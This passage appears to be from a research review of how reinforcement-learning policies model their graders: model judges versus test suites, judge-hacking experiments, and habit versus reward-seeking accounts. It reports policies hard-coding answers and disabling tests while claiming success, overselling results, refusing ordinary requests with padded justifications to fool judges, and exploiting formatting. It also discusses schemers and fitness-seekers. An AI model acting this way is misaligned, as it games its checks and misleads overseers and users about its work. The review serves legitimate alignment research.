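Some alignment researchers put forward another version of this view in August 2026, arguing that each kind of grader produces its own kind of failure. They say training on verifiable rewards produces a "literal genie", which satisfies the check by any means that works, while training against model judges produces a "trickster", which makes its work look better than it is in places where the judge might not notice.

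A request to speed up a slow database query shows the difference. If a program grades the answer by timing one query, a literal genie can store that query's result and return it. If a model judge grades the answer, a trickster can rewrite the query plausibly and claim that it runs much faster, without mentioning that it never measured the speed. Each would probably fail under the other grader, because a judge reading the code could see the stored result and a timer would show that the rewritten query was still slow.

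The account also predicts that a model will learn to trick the judge mainly on harder tasks. If the judge can follow the work, trickery earns no reward and training favors doing the job well. On harder tasks the judge is easier to confuse, so overselling raises the model's reward more. Some heavy users of coding agents complain of a similar pattern, in which the models oversell their results most on large tasks that are hard to check. But these complaints are informal, and training on human ratings could produce the same pattern, because people also lose track of complicated work.

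If this account is right, there may be no single answer to which kind of reward produces more grader-modeling. A literal genie that models its grader represents details such as which values the tests compare and which inputs they use. A trickster represents what a reader will notice and believe. In a contrastive belief test, documents about what test suites reward might change the genie's behavior a great deal and the trickster's hardly at all, while documents about a judge's preferences might do the reverse. The ranking would then depend on which documents the researchers chose. Both failures can also occur without a representation of the grader, since a policy can learn to store results or announce success as a habit.

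If this account is right, a model trained on both kinds of reward will learn to infer from context which kind of grader it faces and adapt to it. Doing so could raise its reward. Suppose programs grade half the tasks and judges grade the rest, and a trick gains 0.1 points when it suits the grader and loses 0.1 when it doesn't. A policy that always uses the same trick gains nothing on average. One that identifies the grader correctly 90 percent of the time, and picks its trick to match, gains 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.08 points per task. Mixing the two kinds of grader therefore rewards the policy for telling them apart, which training on either kind alone would not do.

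It may not be difficult for the policy to tell tasks graded by programs from open-ended requests. Someone who writes a training task usually wants the policy to know what counts as success, so tasks graded by programs tend to include exact goals and output formats. An open-ended request for advice on a program's design looks quite different. But the policy might behave differently on the two without representing a grader, if it has learned one set of habits for tasks with exact goals and another for open-ended requests.

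Critics of the account question whether the type of grader is the right distinction to draw. A model judge that checks mathematical proofs for errors has more in common with a grading program than with a judge of prose style. People who score long transcripts against a rubric do much the same work as a model judge, and a policy might flatter or mislead both in the same way. One critic treats the failures from programs, model judges and human raters as a single problem, in which the policy optimizes a reward that differs from what its developers wanted. On this view, what the grader fails to detect would matter more than whether it is a program or a model.

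### Passing both graders

Some tasks use both a grading program and a model judge. One reply to the account is that each grader rejects the failures that the other misses, so a policy can't succeed on these tasks by switching between two kinds of failure. Training selects for whatever satisfies both graders. In the database example, that might be a rewrite that runs fast on the small test database and comes with a sensible explanation but is still slow on the user's real data.

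Fewer bad answers should get past both graders than past either one alone. If the program wrongly passes 5 percent of bad answers, the judge wrongly accepts 10 percent and their errors are independent, only 0.5 percent get past both. But the errors probably aren't independent, because both graders may fail on the same hard tasks. Suppose all the errors fall on the hardest fifth of the bad answers, and are independent within it. The program then passes 25 percent of that fifth and the judge accepts 50 percent, so 12.5 percent get past both. That is 2.5 percent of all bad answers, five times the earlier figure. Bad answers that get past both graders are also harder for a person to spot, because they work when tested and look reasonable when read.

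The reply depends on the developer combining the two scores so that an answer has to pass both graders to earn a high reward. If the reward is a weighted sum with 90% of the weight on the judge, an answer that fools the judge but fails the program's check still earns 0.9. Multiplying the scores would reduce that reward to zero. StepFun's zero reward for fabricated citations works more like multiplication.

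Failures on tasks with both graders could help distinguish the switching account from this reply. They should be a mixture of literal-genie and trickster behavior if switching is the better description, whereas under joint selection most of them should pass the tests and seem correct to a careful reader while still not doing what the user wanted. Failures across all tasks are less informative, because either process could produce some of each kind.

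### Frequent small stakes and rare large ones

The estimate d × p × m shows how either kind of grader could offer the larger incentive. Take a judge that disagrees with the user on 60 percent of prompts, with 0.05 of a reward scale from 0 to 1 at stake each time. If the policy can predict half of the disagreements, modeling the judge adds 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.015 per prompt. For the test suite in the previous section, with its rare disagreements over the whole reward, the figure was 0.02 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.01. The judge offers half as much again as the tests, but only modest changes are necessary to reverse the order:

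| Change to the example | Gain from modeling the judge | Gain from modeling the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.015 | 0.010 |
| The policy predicts only 30 percent of its disagreements with the judge | 0.009 | 0.010 |
| A clearer rubric halves the stake in each disagreement | 0.0075 | 0.010 |
| Twice as many prompts have ambiguous or faulty tests | 0.015 | 0.020 |
| The policy predicts 90 percent of the tests' quirks | 0.015 | 0.018 |

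All of these numbers are invented, but the changes are plausible. The second row represents the argument that complex judges are hard to guess, and the last row could describe a policy that has found the grading script. Changes in the other direction are just as plausible. If a developer checks the tests carefully and cuts the disagreements from 2 percent to half a percent, the gain from modeling the tests falls to 0.0025.

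The training algorithm can matter more than any of these changes. Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. If the judge's scores for similar answers have a standard deviation of 0.05, a stake of 0.05 becomes one unit of advantage, and the judge's figure rises to 0.6 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.3. When one answer in eight passes the tests, the standard deviation is about 0.33, so a stake of 1 becomes about three units and the tests' figure rises to 0.03. The incentive from the judge is then ten times that from the tests. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the figures remain 0.015 for the judge and 0.01 for the tests.

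Discarding tied groups, as DAPO does, raises the gain from modeling the tests relative to the gain from modeling the judge. If 80 percent of the groups with program grading are ties and none of the groups with quirky tests are, the quirky groups go from 2 percent of all groups to 10 percent of those that remain. Without the division, the gain from modeling the tests rises to 0.05, more than three times the judge's 0.015. With the division, it is about 0.15, still half the judge's 0.3. The share of ties is likely to increase as the policy masters more of its tasks, and groups with ambiguous or faulty tests would then make up more of what it trains on. The judge's taste also gains influence at that stage.

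## The view that training leaves habits, not a model of the grader

On a third view, reinforcement learning mostly leaves a policy with habits, which need no representation of the grader, whether the grader is a program or a model. The incentives worked out so far show how much extra reward a policy could earn by modeling its grader, but not that training produces a policy that does so.

### What a reward strengthens

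This view goes back to an argument from 2022, which Højmark and colleagues cite when they note that a model can collect high reward without representing reward. The argument starts from what a training step does. In policy-gradient methods, the family that includes GRPO, each answer moves the policy's weights by an amount proportional to

A × ∇ log π(answer | prompt)

Here A is the answer's advantage, π(answer | prompt) is the probability the policy gave to the answer, and ∇ log π is the change in weights that raises that probability fastest. The judge affects this expression only through A. The expression does not favor computations that refer to the judge over others that made the answer likely.

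If the summarizer writes "the drug clearly works," a positive advantage strengthens whatever led it to write that sentence. The cause could be a tendency to follow a result with a firm statement, or the influence of an estimate that the judge would score the sentence highly.

The researcher who made this argument imagined a robot that puts trash in a can and gets a reward when a person then presses a button. The robot's computations at that point are about trash, so the reward strengthens those computations. The robot may later learn that the button causes the reward and still have no reason to press it. He saw no more reason to expect the robot to seek reward than to expect it to seek blue walls if it had done all its work in a blue room.

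Training that selects for high reward selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. This is a reply to the objection that such training should produce policies that aim at reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of a game-playing agent rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right.

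The argument was originally made against a stronger claim than grader-modeling, namely that trained systems would come to prefer getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. That claim is closer to reward-channel focus. A summarizer can estimate its judge's scores and use the estimate without having that preference. About grader-modeling, the argument therefore shows only that reward doesn't create it automatically.

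The argument is even weaker for language models. The robot starts with no information about rewards, while a language model has been pretrained on text about graders, exams and reinforcement learning before its own reinforcement learning begins. In 2025 the researcher acknowledged that he had overlooked this and withdrew his claim that thoughts about reward would arise too late for training to reinforce them. He still predicted that ordinary reinforcement learning would not produce a system that prefers the reward signal to the task. The forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target* mentions a critic, gwern, who holds that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms.

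### Reflexes and pursuit

A 2026 essay by a daily user of these models describes the distinction in terms of behavior people can observe in conversation. It separates reflexes, which stay the same whatever the model learns about its situation, from pursuit, which changes form to keep getting a payoff. Reflexes in this sense are habits, and pursuing the grader's approval is reward-seeking.

The essay's main example is the stock phrases and other stylistic tics of models such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. A user can convince Fable that a phrase doesn't work on him, and Fable can explain exactly why, but it still has great trouble avoiding it. The essayist sees the same pattern when Claude Opus models oversell their work. Opus readily accepts that he dislikes this but keeps doing it. He concludes that the overselling is a reflex, because if Opus did it to please him, his complaint would have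 removed the reason.

He suspects that model judges produce such reflexes because developers apply the same judge to many tasks and simple verbal patterns satisfy it. Whoever wrote the rubric may have expected candid-sounding phrases to make readers trust the model, but the judge checks only for the phrases. So a policy can earn the reward by using them everywhere, without estimating how any particular reader will react.

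The test has a gap because the complaint is evidence of what the user thinks, not of what the judge rewards. A policy that optimizes for its judge's approval could ignore the complaint if it predicts that the judge rewards confident reports regardless of what the user thinks. The essayist partly addresses this in a footnote about how the model represents its judge. A judge that scored user satisfaction would see the complaint in the transcript and give the next boast a lower score, so a model that represented that judge accurately would stop boasting. Since the boasting continues, he infers that the real judge checks something only distantly related to satisfaction. But the model could still have an accurate representation of a judge that crude.

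Three kinds of summarizer would respond as follows if the judge rewards overselling and ignores complaints:

| What the policy learned | The user complains | Credible news arrives that the judge now penalizes overselling | The task is unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| A habit | Keeps overselling | Keeps overselling | Falls back on stock phrases |
| A fixed estimate of the judge's scores | Keeps overselling | Keeps overselling | Writes what the old judge would have scored highest |
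| Reward-seeking | Keeps overselling | Stops | Writes what it believes the judge scores highest |

The user's complaint doesn't help us tell the policies apart. We can identify the reward-seeking policy using news about the grader, so the contrastive belief test changes beliefs about the grader, although so far only in coding tasks.

The essayist accepts that models adapt to their beliefs about graders in some settings. He thinks that when a task looks like an exam or a benchmark, they work out the scoring and pursue a high score by any means they can find. He disputes that they do this in ordinary use. He works almost every day with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that cheated so often in METR's evaluation, and can't recall seeing it cheat. His explanation is that models can tell graded tasks from ordinary requests and behave differently on each.

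He also describes an informal, uncontrolled comparison. When he had a model judge score a Claude model's attempts and fed the scores back, Claude fixated on raising the score and found solutions that met the rubric's wording but not its intent. When he gave Claude the same rubric as a description of what he wanted, without scores, the results were much closer to what he intended.

Other users have had worse experiences. One wrote a few hundred tests, told a coding agent to continue until they all passed, and returned hours later to a report of success. The agent had disabled 15 tests and hard-coded the answers to 10 others. The case fits the essayist's explanation because the task had an explicit measure of success. But the agent had also worked unsupervised for hours, and the user suspects that this matters more than whether a task looks graded.

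### Different behavior in different contexts

Another account from 2026, often called split personas, explains how training could attach different behavior to different contexts. Rewarding a behavior makes it more likely in general, and especially in contexts like the one where it was rewarded. Training on other tasks can cancel the general effect while leaving much of the context-specific one.

Suppose the judge rewards confidence in summaries of clinical trials and caution in summaries of theory papers. Treat the policy's tendency to sound confident as the sum of a general part and a part specific to each kind of paper. Training on the clinical summaries raises the general part and the clinical part by 1 each. Training on the theory summaries then lowers the general part back to 0 and the theory part to −1. The policy ends up with two styles, each cued by the kind of paper. In the full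 account, a persona includes beliefs as well as style. For example, a model might believe it is in a simulation whenever a coding task is complex enough.

None of this requires the model to represent the grader. The account's author imagines training a model to answer with a single token (a word or part of one) whenever "banana" appears in the prompt. He doubts that the model would represent a grader who prefers very short answers to those prompts.

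He offers a similar explanation for models that mention graders in their reasoning. A well-behaved model almost never reasons that it will now cheat, so training rarely has such reasoning to reinforce. But the model may sometimes reason that the grader would want a certain shortcut, and if the shortcut earns reward, training reinforces that remark too. The remark then becomes a general-purpose excuse rather than a prediction about the grader. He gives this explanation a probability of about 30 percent and reports no new experiments to support any of his account.

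A researcher who worked on the contrastive belief test replied to both accounts. He thought the essayist relied too much on his own experience, since other users regularly see models cheat in everyday coding. He also disputed the essayist's suggestion that skill at software design, which no program can grade, must have carried over from training on gradable tasks. He pointed out that developers commonly use model graders with model-written rubrics, so they may be training that skill directly. The essayist answered that he was already convinced that models adapt to what they believe graders want. They still disagreed, mostly about how rigid the behavior is and in which contexts.

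The same researcher agreed with much of the split-personas account. He accepted that a wish to please graders can't explain everything, and he saw support for context-dependent behavior in Anthropic's reward-hacking experiment on Claude Opus 4.8. But he doubted that models mention graders only to excuse misbehavior. OpenAI found that reasoning about rewards and oversight increased over part of o3's training, and he reported that by the end of training this reasoning was associated with higher reward even when the model hadn't misbehaved. He also asked what the account would have predicted before these results were known.

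The account's author proposed a test in reply. Researchers would take a model that often reasons about graders, train it to use very simple language whenever the user mentions a giraffe, and then ask it what the grader wants. If it answers that the grader wants simple language in those conversations, it may be using the grader's preferences as a concept, but the answer would be weak evidence on its own because the model could work out the preference afterward from its own behavior.

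### When many habits become a model

Some readers of the essay objected that there is no sharp line between reflexes and pursuit. As training becomes more varied, a policy's reflexes have to respond to more features of the situation. Enough reflexes, each triggered by its own cue about grading, might function together as a model of the grader.

If ten yes-or-no cues affect which tone the judge prefers, there are 1,024 possible combinations of cues. A policy could learn a separate habit for each combination, or it could learn one weight per cue, add up the weights of the cues present, and sound confident when the total is high. If the total tracks the judge's preference and determines the tone, the policy is modeling the grader, because it represents what the judge rewards and acts on it. This is true even if nothing in the network resembles a thought about a judge.

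If training covered only 500 of the 1,024 combinations, separate habits would give no guidance on the other 524, while the ten weights could still pick the preferred tone. If they did, the weights might be tracking either what the judge rewards or what readers want, and we could tell which only from combinations where the judge and the readers disagree. A policy with ten well-chosen weights could still fail to respond to any new information about its judge, so a complicated set of habits can amount to a model of the grader without any reward-seeking.

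### What training selects for

If several strategies earn the same reward, something other than reward must determine which one the model learns. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* approaches this by considering which patterns of computation inside a model cause themselves to survive training, and it describes three kinds that could do so equally well. Fitness-seekers aim at reward or at influence over the deployed model's behavior. Schemers seek that influence as a means to long-term power. Kludges are collections of narrower drives, such as hard-coding test results and flattering the user, that together earn high reward.

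All three can behave identically during training and then behave differently in deployment. A fitness-seeker looks for new ways to score well, while a kludge is unlikely to pursue strategies very different from anything in its training. The framework leaves out how a model's own reflection affects its motivations, though its author thinks this might matter more than anything the framework includes.

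Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that simplicity could favor fitness-seekers over kludges. A single goal that works in every context may be reinforced in every context, whereas a drive to flatter the user is reinforced only in conversations. By the same argument, schemers are at a disadvantage to fitness-seekers because they need extra reasoning about their long-term aims, and training may never exercise that reasoning. Simplicity favors fitness-seekers over kludges only to the extent that training is varied, and Redwood Research considers it far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise.

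*Physics of RL* puts the role of variety into a mathematical toy model. Its author, Meinke, sorts a policy's answers into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that don't, and he lets the policy get better at both. The core of such a model is simple. Let q be the probability that the policy reasons about the grader, s₁ its average reward when it does, and s₂ its average reward when it doesn't. Policy-gradient training changes the log-odds of q at a rate proportional to

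q × (1 − q) × (s₁ − s₂)

If the policy reasons about the grader in one answer in a thousand, q × (1 − q) is about 0.001. At one answer in two, it is 0.25, so the same difference in reward produces an update 250 times as large. While q is small, nearly all the answers use the habit, and this practice raises s₂. If the habit reaches the maximum score first, the difference in reward disappears and q stops growing. Reasoning about the grader takes over on a single task only if it starts with a large enough advantage or improves fast enough to gain one.

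Training on more tasks can favor modeling the grader, because skill at working out what graders want may carry over to tasks where a habit learned on another task may be useless. In Meinke's simulations, the less often a policy reasoned about reward at the start, the more varied its training had to be before that reasoning took over. The relation was roughly a straight line on logarithmic axes. The result depends on the assumptions that reasoning about reward raises scores on average and that it transfers between tasks at least as well as narrower skills do. Meinke offers it as a hypothesis and doesn't fit it to any real training run.

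### Few graders, stable tastes and costly guesses

The toy model also implies that training against few graders should favor habits over modeling the grader, because skill at modeling graders then has little chance to transfer to new ones. Variety among graders matters only if the policy can detect it, and picking judges at random for each prompt adds none that it can detect.

Stable tastes favor habits too, and more strongly when the policy predicts imperfectly. Return to the judge whose preferred tone is worth half a point, and let f be the share of prompts on which it prefers confidence. A policy that always sounds confident earns 0.5 × f on average. One that predicts the preferred tone correctly with probability a, at a cost of c points per answer, earns 0.5 × a − c. Prediction pays only if

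a > f + 2c

If a response earns 0.5 points for matching the judge's preference and nothing otherwise, and the judge prefers confidence on 95 percent of prompts, a habit of always sounding confident earns 0.475 points on average. A policy that predicts the judge's preference correctly 90 percent of the time earns 0.45, even with no penalty for predicting. If the judge prefers confidence on only 60 percent of prompts, predicting earns more than the habit once its accuracy exceeds 60 percent, and a penalty of 0.05 points for predicting raises that threshold to 70 percent. A policy that can tell which of its predictions are doubtful can do better by falling back on the habit in those cases.

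A penalty on long answers or long reasoning could favor habits over modeling the grader. *Physics of RL* leaves out such penalties, and one commenter argued that its model needs a cost term. But a cost term would not always favor habits. A general skill at guessing what graders want might take less of a network's capacity than hundreds of separate habits, and a length penalty would not discourage a policy from making the guess without writing it down.

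### Predictions for judged rewards

On this view, training against a single judge with fixed instructions and consistent preferences should produce mostly habits, even if those preferences account for much of the reward. Test suites differ from one coding task to the next, and hard tasks often require several attempts, so a policy gains more from working out what each grader checks. Verifiable rewards might therefore lead to more grader-modeling than judged rewards, because the graders vary more and not because programs miss more of what users want. The order could reverse if developers used many judges or rubrics with different preferences and the prompts revealed which one applied. Rubrics written for individual prompts provide some of this variety, although a policy could predict much of their content from subject knowledge alone.

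If the view is right, a summarizer trained with a single judge that rewards confident prose should match the description of a habit in the table above. Its scores should drop under a judge that rewards hedging and recover only through further training. A summarizer that started hedging as soon as it was told about the new judge would be a counterexample.

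## Whether policies fit one judge or what judges share

Habits that suit one judge should score lower under a judge with different preferences. Researchers can check this with little effort by training a policy against one judge and having another score the same answers. If the gains disappear, the policy learned something particular to its own judge. Gains that persist are harder to interpret, because the answers may have improved or the two judges may make the same mistakes.

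### A reference judge and its students

Liu and colleagues made this comparison in an experiment. Their reference judge, an OpenAI model with public weights called gpt-oss-120b, scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, and they trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores. Some of these smaller judges gave a score without reasoning first. The others, the reasoning judges, learned to imitate the reference judge's written reasoning and then went through reinforcement learning, with a reward that fell with the square of the gap between their score and the reference judge's. The policies were trained only against the smaller judges, and the reference judge scored their answers to held-out prompts.

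Nearly every policy eventually got almost the highest possible score from its own judge. With non-reasoning judges, the reference judge's scores rose at first and then collapsed. Larger judges delayed the collapse, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge didn't prevent it. With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the reference judge's scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then jumped.

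The researchers read about 100 outputs of one Llama policy with 8 billion parameters and found that it earned its high scores by consistently refusing ordinary requests and adding text that made the refusals look justified. The judge's instructions already included rules against such tricks, and the reference judge still missed this one after the researchers added more rules aimed at it.

The same deception worked on GPT-4.1, a judge from outside the experiment. In the benchmark Arena-Hard-V2, GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. On creative-writing prompts, the Llama policy beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90 percent of the time, close to OpenAI's o3 at 92 percent. It scored only 39 percent on the benchmark's hard prompts, and the experiment's two Qwen policies did not do as well as the Llama policy.

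A judge's agreement with the reference judge did not predict which policies would win the reference judge over:

| Judge used in training | Agreement with the reference judge (maximum 100) | Reference judge's scores late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Collapsed |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from the reference judge | 89.7 | Collapsed |
| 4B, reasoning learned without imitation | 85.1 | Collapsed |
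| 4B, reasoning learned by imitation | 85.9 | Rose |
| 8B, reasoning learned by imitation | 89.3 | Rose |

The two judges in the last rows had learned from the reference judge's written reasoning. A judge that copies this reasoning may also copy its mistakes, which would explain how a policy learned to fool a reference judge it had never trained against. Copying was not enough by itself, because policies trained with a 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge still got falling scores from the reference judge. Copying also can't explain the success with GPT-4.1, since none of the judges learned from it. But GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI, so they may share weaknesses that another company's judge would lack.

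### Finding a weakness by trial

Transfer from one judge to another shows that the judges share a weakness, but not how the policy found it. The Llama policy could have found it by trial, since its judge had scored about 700,000 of its answers by step 700. If a few early answers contained part of the deception and scored well, training would have made such answers more common, whether or not the policy represented any judge.

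Selection alone would produce the sudden rise in scores, even without a moment of insight. Suppose a strategy starts out in one answer in a thousand and always outscores the alternative by the same amount. Under the growth formula from the previous section, its share stays below 5 percent for about 98 percent of the time it takes to reach half of all answers. GRPO's division by the standard deviation lowers that 98 percent to about 87 percent. Either way, the scores stay nearly flat for most of the run and then jump.

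Trial and error also has limits, because a policy can't learn from an answer it never writes. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), most policies had earlier training that made them occasionally produce certain deceptive patterns. One policy without that training was trained against a judge included as a positive control. It produced only 5 such responses in 76,800 attempts and never adopted the pattern. A policy that could work out the judge's weakness would not have needed the earlier training. However, these were small policies in short runs, and a more capable model might have worked it out.

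Liu and colleagues also trained a Llama policy with a judge that compares pairs of answers. This policy learned a somewhat different deception, suited to comparisons, and scored 86 percent on Arena-Hard's hard prompts. A policy that models its grader would produce this closer fit between deception and grader. But selection alone could also have produced it, because a trick that makes the rival answer look worse gets no reward from a judge that sees one answer at a time.

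Not every exploit transfers to another judge. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) tested whether exploits that policies had found against Qwen judges also fooled a Llama judge. Exploits found against two of the Qwen judges transferred partly, scoring from 0.07 to 0.36 on the study's measure. Those found against the smallest judge hardly transferred, scoring 0.05 and −0.18. A plausible explanation is that weak judges have many flaws of their own, which policies find first, while stronger judges have mainly the weaknesses that other judges share. The results of Liu and colleagues fit this explanation. If it is right, a second judge becomes a less useful check as the training judge improves.

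All of this evidence concerns exploits. Refusing a request is a plain failure, so a high score for a refusal doesn't show which of several acceptable answers a judge prefers, or whether a policy can predict that preference.

### Mistakes by the judge and gaps in the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues measured two kinds of failure: a judge crediting criteria an answer doesn't meet, and a rubric omitting something important. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or gpt-oss-120b as the judge. Both judges used the same rubrics, which a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then applied to the policy's answers. On the untrained policy's answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83 percent of medical criteria and 76 percent of science criteria, while gpt-oss-120b agreed on 92 percent of each.

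Every 25 steps, the researchers computed the share, by weight, of the training judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini, this share rose during training from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. With gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15 and 28 percent and showed no upward trend.

In about a third of the 53,447 cases of undeserved credit, the answer met only part of a criterion. In another third, the judge credited something not stated in the answer, and in most of the rest, the judge checked only whether the answer touched on the right topic. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as gpt-oss-120b, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same. The policies thus seem to have exploited weaknesses that the two judges share to different degrees. However, both judges come from OpenAI, and the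 measure misses any mistake that even one panel member also made.

Larger policies did not exploit GPT-4o-mini more. In medicine, the policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters all started near 39 percent and ended about 25 points higher. If the policies had been predicting the judge, the larger ones should arguably have been better at it. This is weak evidence that they were not predicting it, because all three models are small by current standards.

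The researchers also had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then computed the probability it assigned to those answers without the rubric. The smaller the drop in probability, the more the policy already writes as if it had seen the rubric. With gpt-oss-120b as the judge, the drop shrank until the end of training. With GPT-4o-mini, it stopped shrinking partway through, while the judge's scores kept rising. Those later gains must have come from something other than writing what the rubric asks for, probably the judge's mistakes. Even a steadily shrinking drop would not show that a policy represents the rubric, because a habit of including doses and warnings could have the same effect.

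The second kind of failure appeared even with the stronger judge. In medicine, the three models on the panel preferred the trained policy's answers to the original model's on 85.8 percent of prompts when they used the rubric. Without it, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 percent. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers gained about one point in completeness but lost nearly three in conciseness, about one in relevance and slightly less than one in factual accuracy. Criteria that reward including something carried about 90 percent of the rubrics' weight, so longer answers had more chances to score.

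A second judge with the same rubric would not have caught this. The policy had learned what the rubric rewards, and any judge that applies the rubric faithfully rewards it too. The longer answers are also hard to classify because many were probably acceptable on their own, though worse overall than the answers they replaced. The researchers trained one policy in each setting, so they could not measure how much the results vary between runs.

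### A taste for headings

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, April 2026) describes an exploit that turned up by accident in an unrelated project. In 12 of the project's 16 training runs, GPT-4o graded answers to factual questions against a reference answer. The exploit appeared in one of those 12 runs. Around step 400, the share of answers that GPT-4o marked correct on a separate set of questions jumped from about 5 to about 95 percent.

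On a fixed sample of 150 of those questions at the end of training, GPT-4o marked 31.3 percent of the answers correct, but only 6.7 percent contained the reference answer. Su does not explain why this figure is so much lower than the one during training. The policy had learned to write longer answers with headings, bullet points and sections labeled as context. Chance can't account for the inflated scores, because GPT-4o gave at least 95 percent of the answers the same grade in all five repetitions.

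Su then had GPT-4o add similar formatting to other policies' answers without changing their content, which raised their scores by 7 to 13 points. Every policy that GPT-4o graded could therefore have exploited its preference for structure, but only one learned to. Since GPT-4o also did the reformatting, it may have corrected a few answers, which would overstate the effect.

The case shows that a judge can have strong stylistic preferences even when it has a reference answer, which should leave little room for them. But it is mainly evidence about exploits, because most of the answers whose scores rose were wrong. Su did not test whether formatting also decides between two correct answers, or whether the policy would drop its headings if told that the judge penalized them. The policy also used headings on questions unlike its training data, which is consistent with a habit.

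### Full sentences and lost languages

Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, report a larger experiment at the Indian company Gnani.AI. They trained a 26-billion-parameter judge and used it to improve an unreleased model for English and eight Indian languages. The model's scores rose by 13 points on a coding benchmark and by 9 on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Programs can grade both tests, so these gains went beyond matching the judge's preferences.

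The model lost 24 to 38 points, however, on tests that ask for a short answer copied from a passage. It still found the answers about as often as before, but it now wrapped them in sentences, adding a median of 9 to 17 tokens. The tests use a score called F1, which combines the share of the response that matches the reference answer (precision) with the share of the reference answer that the response contains (recall):

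F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the reference answer has two tokens and the response contains both plus nine others, precision is 2/11 and recall is 1. F1 then falls from 1 to about 0.31, even though the response still contains the answer.

Most readers would accept a full sentence, so this is a rare measurement of how training against a judge changes answers that remain acceptable. The researchers conclude that a conversational style spread to a task that calls for bare answers. They don't report how much the judge preferred full sentences. Either a habit or a fixed estimate of the judge's scores would explain the result, because a policy with either one would keep using the style on a test that penalizes it.

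Other losses were real failures. On tasks that required translation into English, the share of output in the right script fell from 98.6 to 24.5 percent, often because the model copied the source text. The judge also never saw the reasoning the model wrote before answering. When the researchers added a bonus for the shortest reasoning, the average length of the reasoning fell from 6,020 characters to zero while the judge's scores improved.

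Training on program-graded tasks had a similar side effect in the company's released version of the model. The share of reading questions in Indian languages that it answered in English rose from 8.7 to 91.7 percent, because the rewards did not require answers to be in the language of the question. A policy can thus neglect what the grader doesn't check even when the grader is a program, although the two runs differ in too many ways for a matched comparison.

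The project's judge also separated answers that a program would have scored the same. The policy wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and the judge compared neighboring answers around a ring, ranking one above the other in each pair. This guaranteed some spread of rewards in every group of 16, even if the answers were equally good. When the researchers had programs grade 30 percent of the prompts, 35 to 49 percent of the program-graded groups ended in ties and dropped out of training, while every judged group stayed in. The ratio of judged to program-graded groups therefore rose from the intended 70 to 30 to roughly 80 to 20. It is unknown how far the forced rankings reflected quality, taste or chance.

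### What policies pick up among acceptable answers

Liu, Harrington and colleagues found that answer length varied with which of four judges a policy was trained against, which is cleaner evidence that policies fit one judge. Every run used the same starting model and rubrics, so the judge is the likely cause. Some of the length seems to have been unnecessary, since a length penalty cut the average answer under GPT-4o-mini from 3,869 to 1,815 characters and the policy's benchmark score went from 0.296 to 0.314. But that evaluation cut answers off at about 4,000 characters, so longer answers may have raised scores more during training than they did there. A policy can also learn a preferred length without predicting anything about the judge.

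Finer-grained scoring may give a judge's taste more influence, but it may also carry more information about quality. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared judges that gave yes-or-no verdicts on each criterion with judges that rated each criterion from 0 to 10. The ratings produced fewer ties and led to better policies in 10 of 16 comparisons, although they were not consistently more accurate. At first sight, this suggests that small differences in score reflect differences in quality.

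The advantage depended on the training judge, however. Ratings won seven of eight comparisons when that judge was gpt-oss-20b, but only three of eight when it was a Qwen model. The final scores came from gpt-oss-120b, a larger model from the same family as gpt-oss-20b. Finer ratings may have taught the policies to give better answers, or to match preferences that the two gpt-oss models share. Scores from a judge outside that family would help distinguish between these explanations.

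*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) comes closest to showing what a policy learns from a judge's verdicts. In 814 training runs, Yue and Vance taught models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or abstain. One judge wrongly rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about capitals of former states. The policy trained against it refused to name 98 percent of such capitals on new questions. To check the cause, they changed only those 12 verdicts by hand in another run, and refusals rose from 5 to 90 percent.

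When a judge rewarded a wrong answer, the policy memorized that answer for that one question, and the error did not spread to new questions. Only a regularity across a whole category carried over, and a policy can follow such a regularity by habit. Abstaining isn't an exploit, so the result extends beyond the usual cases of cheating. It also suggests that small policies can predict a judge only to a limited extent, since they seem to learn its general tendencies and very little about its individual verdicts.

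### Rotating and averaging judges

If a policy has fitted one judge, training against several should help. Suppose one judge in a pool of five gives confident prose an extra half point on a ten-point scale, and the other four ignore tone. If the developer picks a judge at random for each prompt, confident prose gains only 0.1 points on average. If all five judges add the same bonus, it still gains the full half point.

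Averaging the five scores also reduces the extra reward to 0.1 points, but standard GRPO can undo the benefit. Suppose two of four equally good summaries are confident and the four don't differ in any other way. A single judge that favors confidence scores the confident pair half a point higher, and the average scores it a tenth of a point higher, but the advantages are +1 and −1 in both cases. With random rotation, only one group in five gets these advantages, and the rest are ties. Real answers also differ in other ways, which dilutes the effect of the judge's preference, but averaging protects least when answers are nearly equal.

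Setting a minimum for the standard deviation in the formula restores the protection. Raj and colleagues used a minimum of 0.05 in one training run. On a scale from 0 to 1, the half-point taste becomes 0.05, and with this minimum the single judge's advantages shrink to +0.5 and −0.5. Averaging five judges then reduces them to +0.1 and −0.1.

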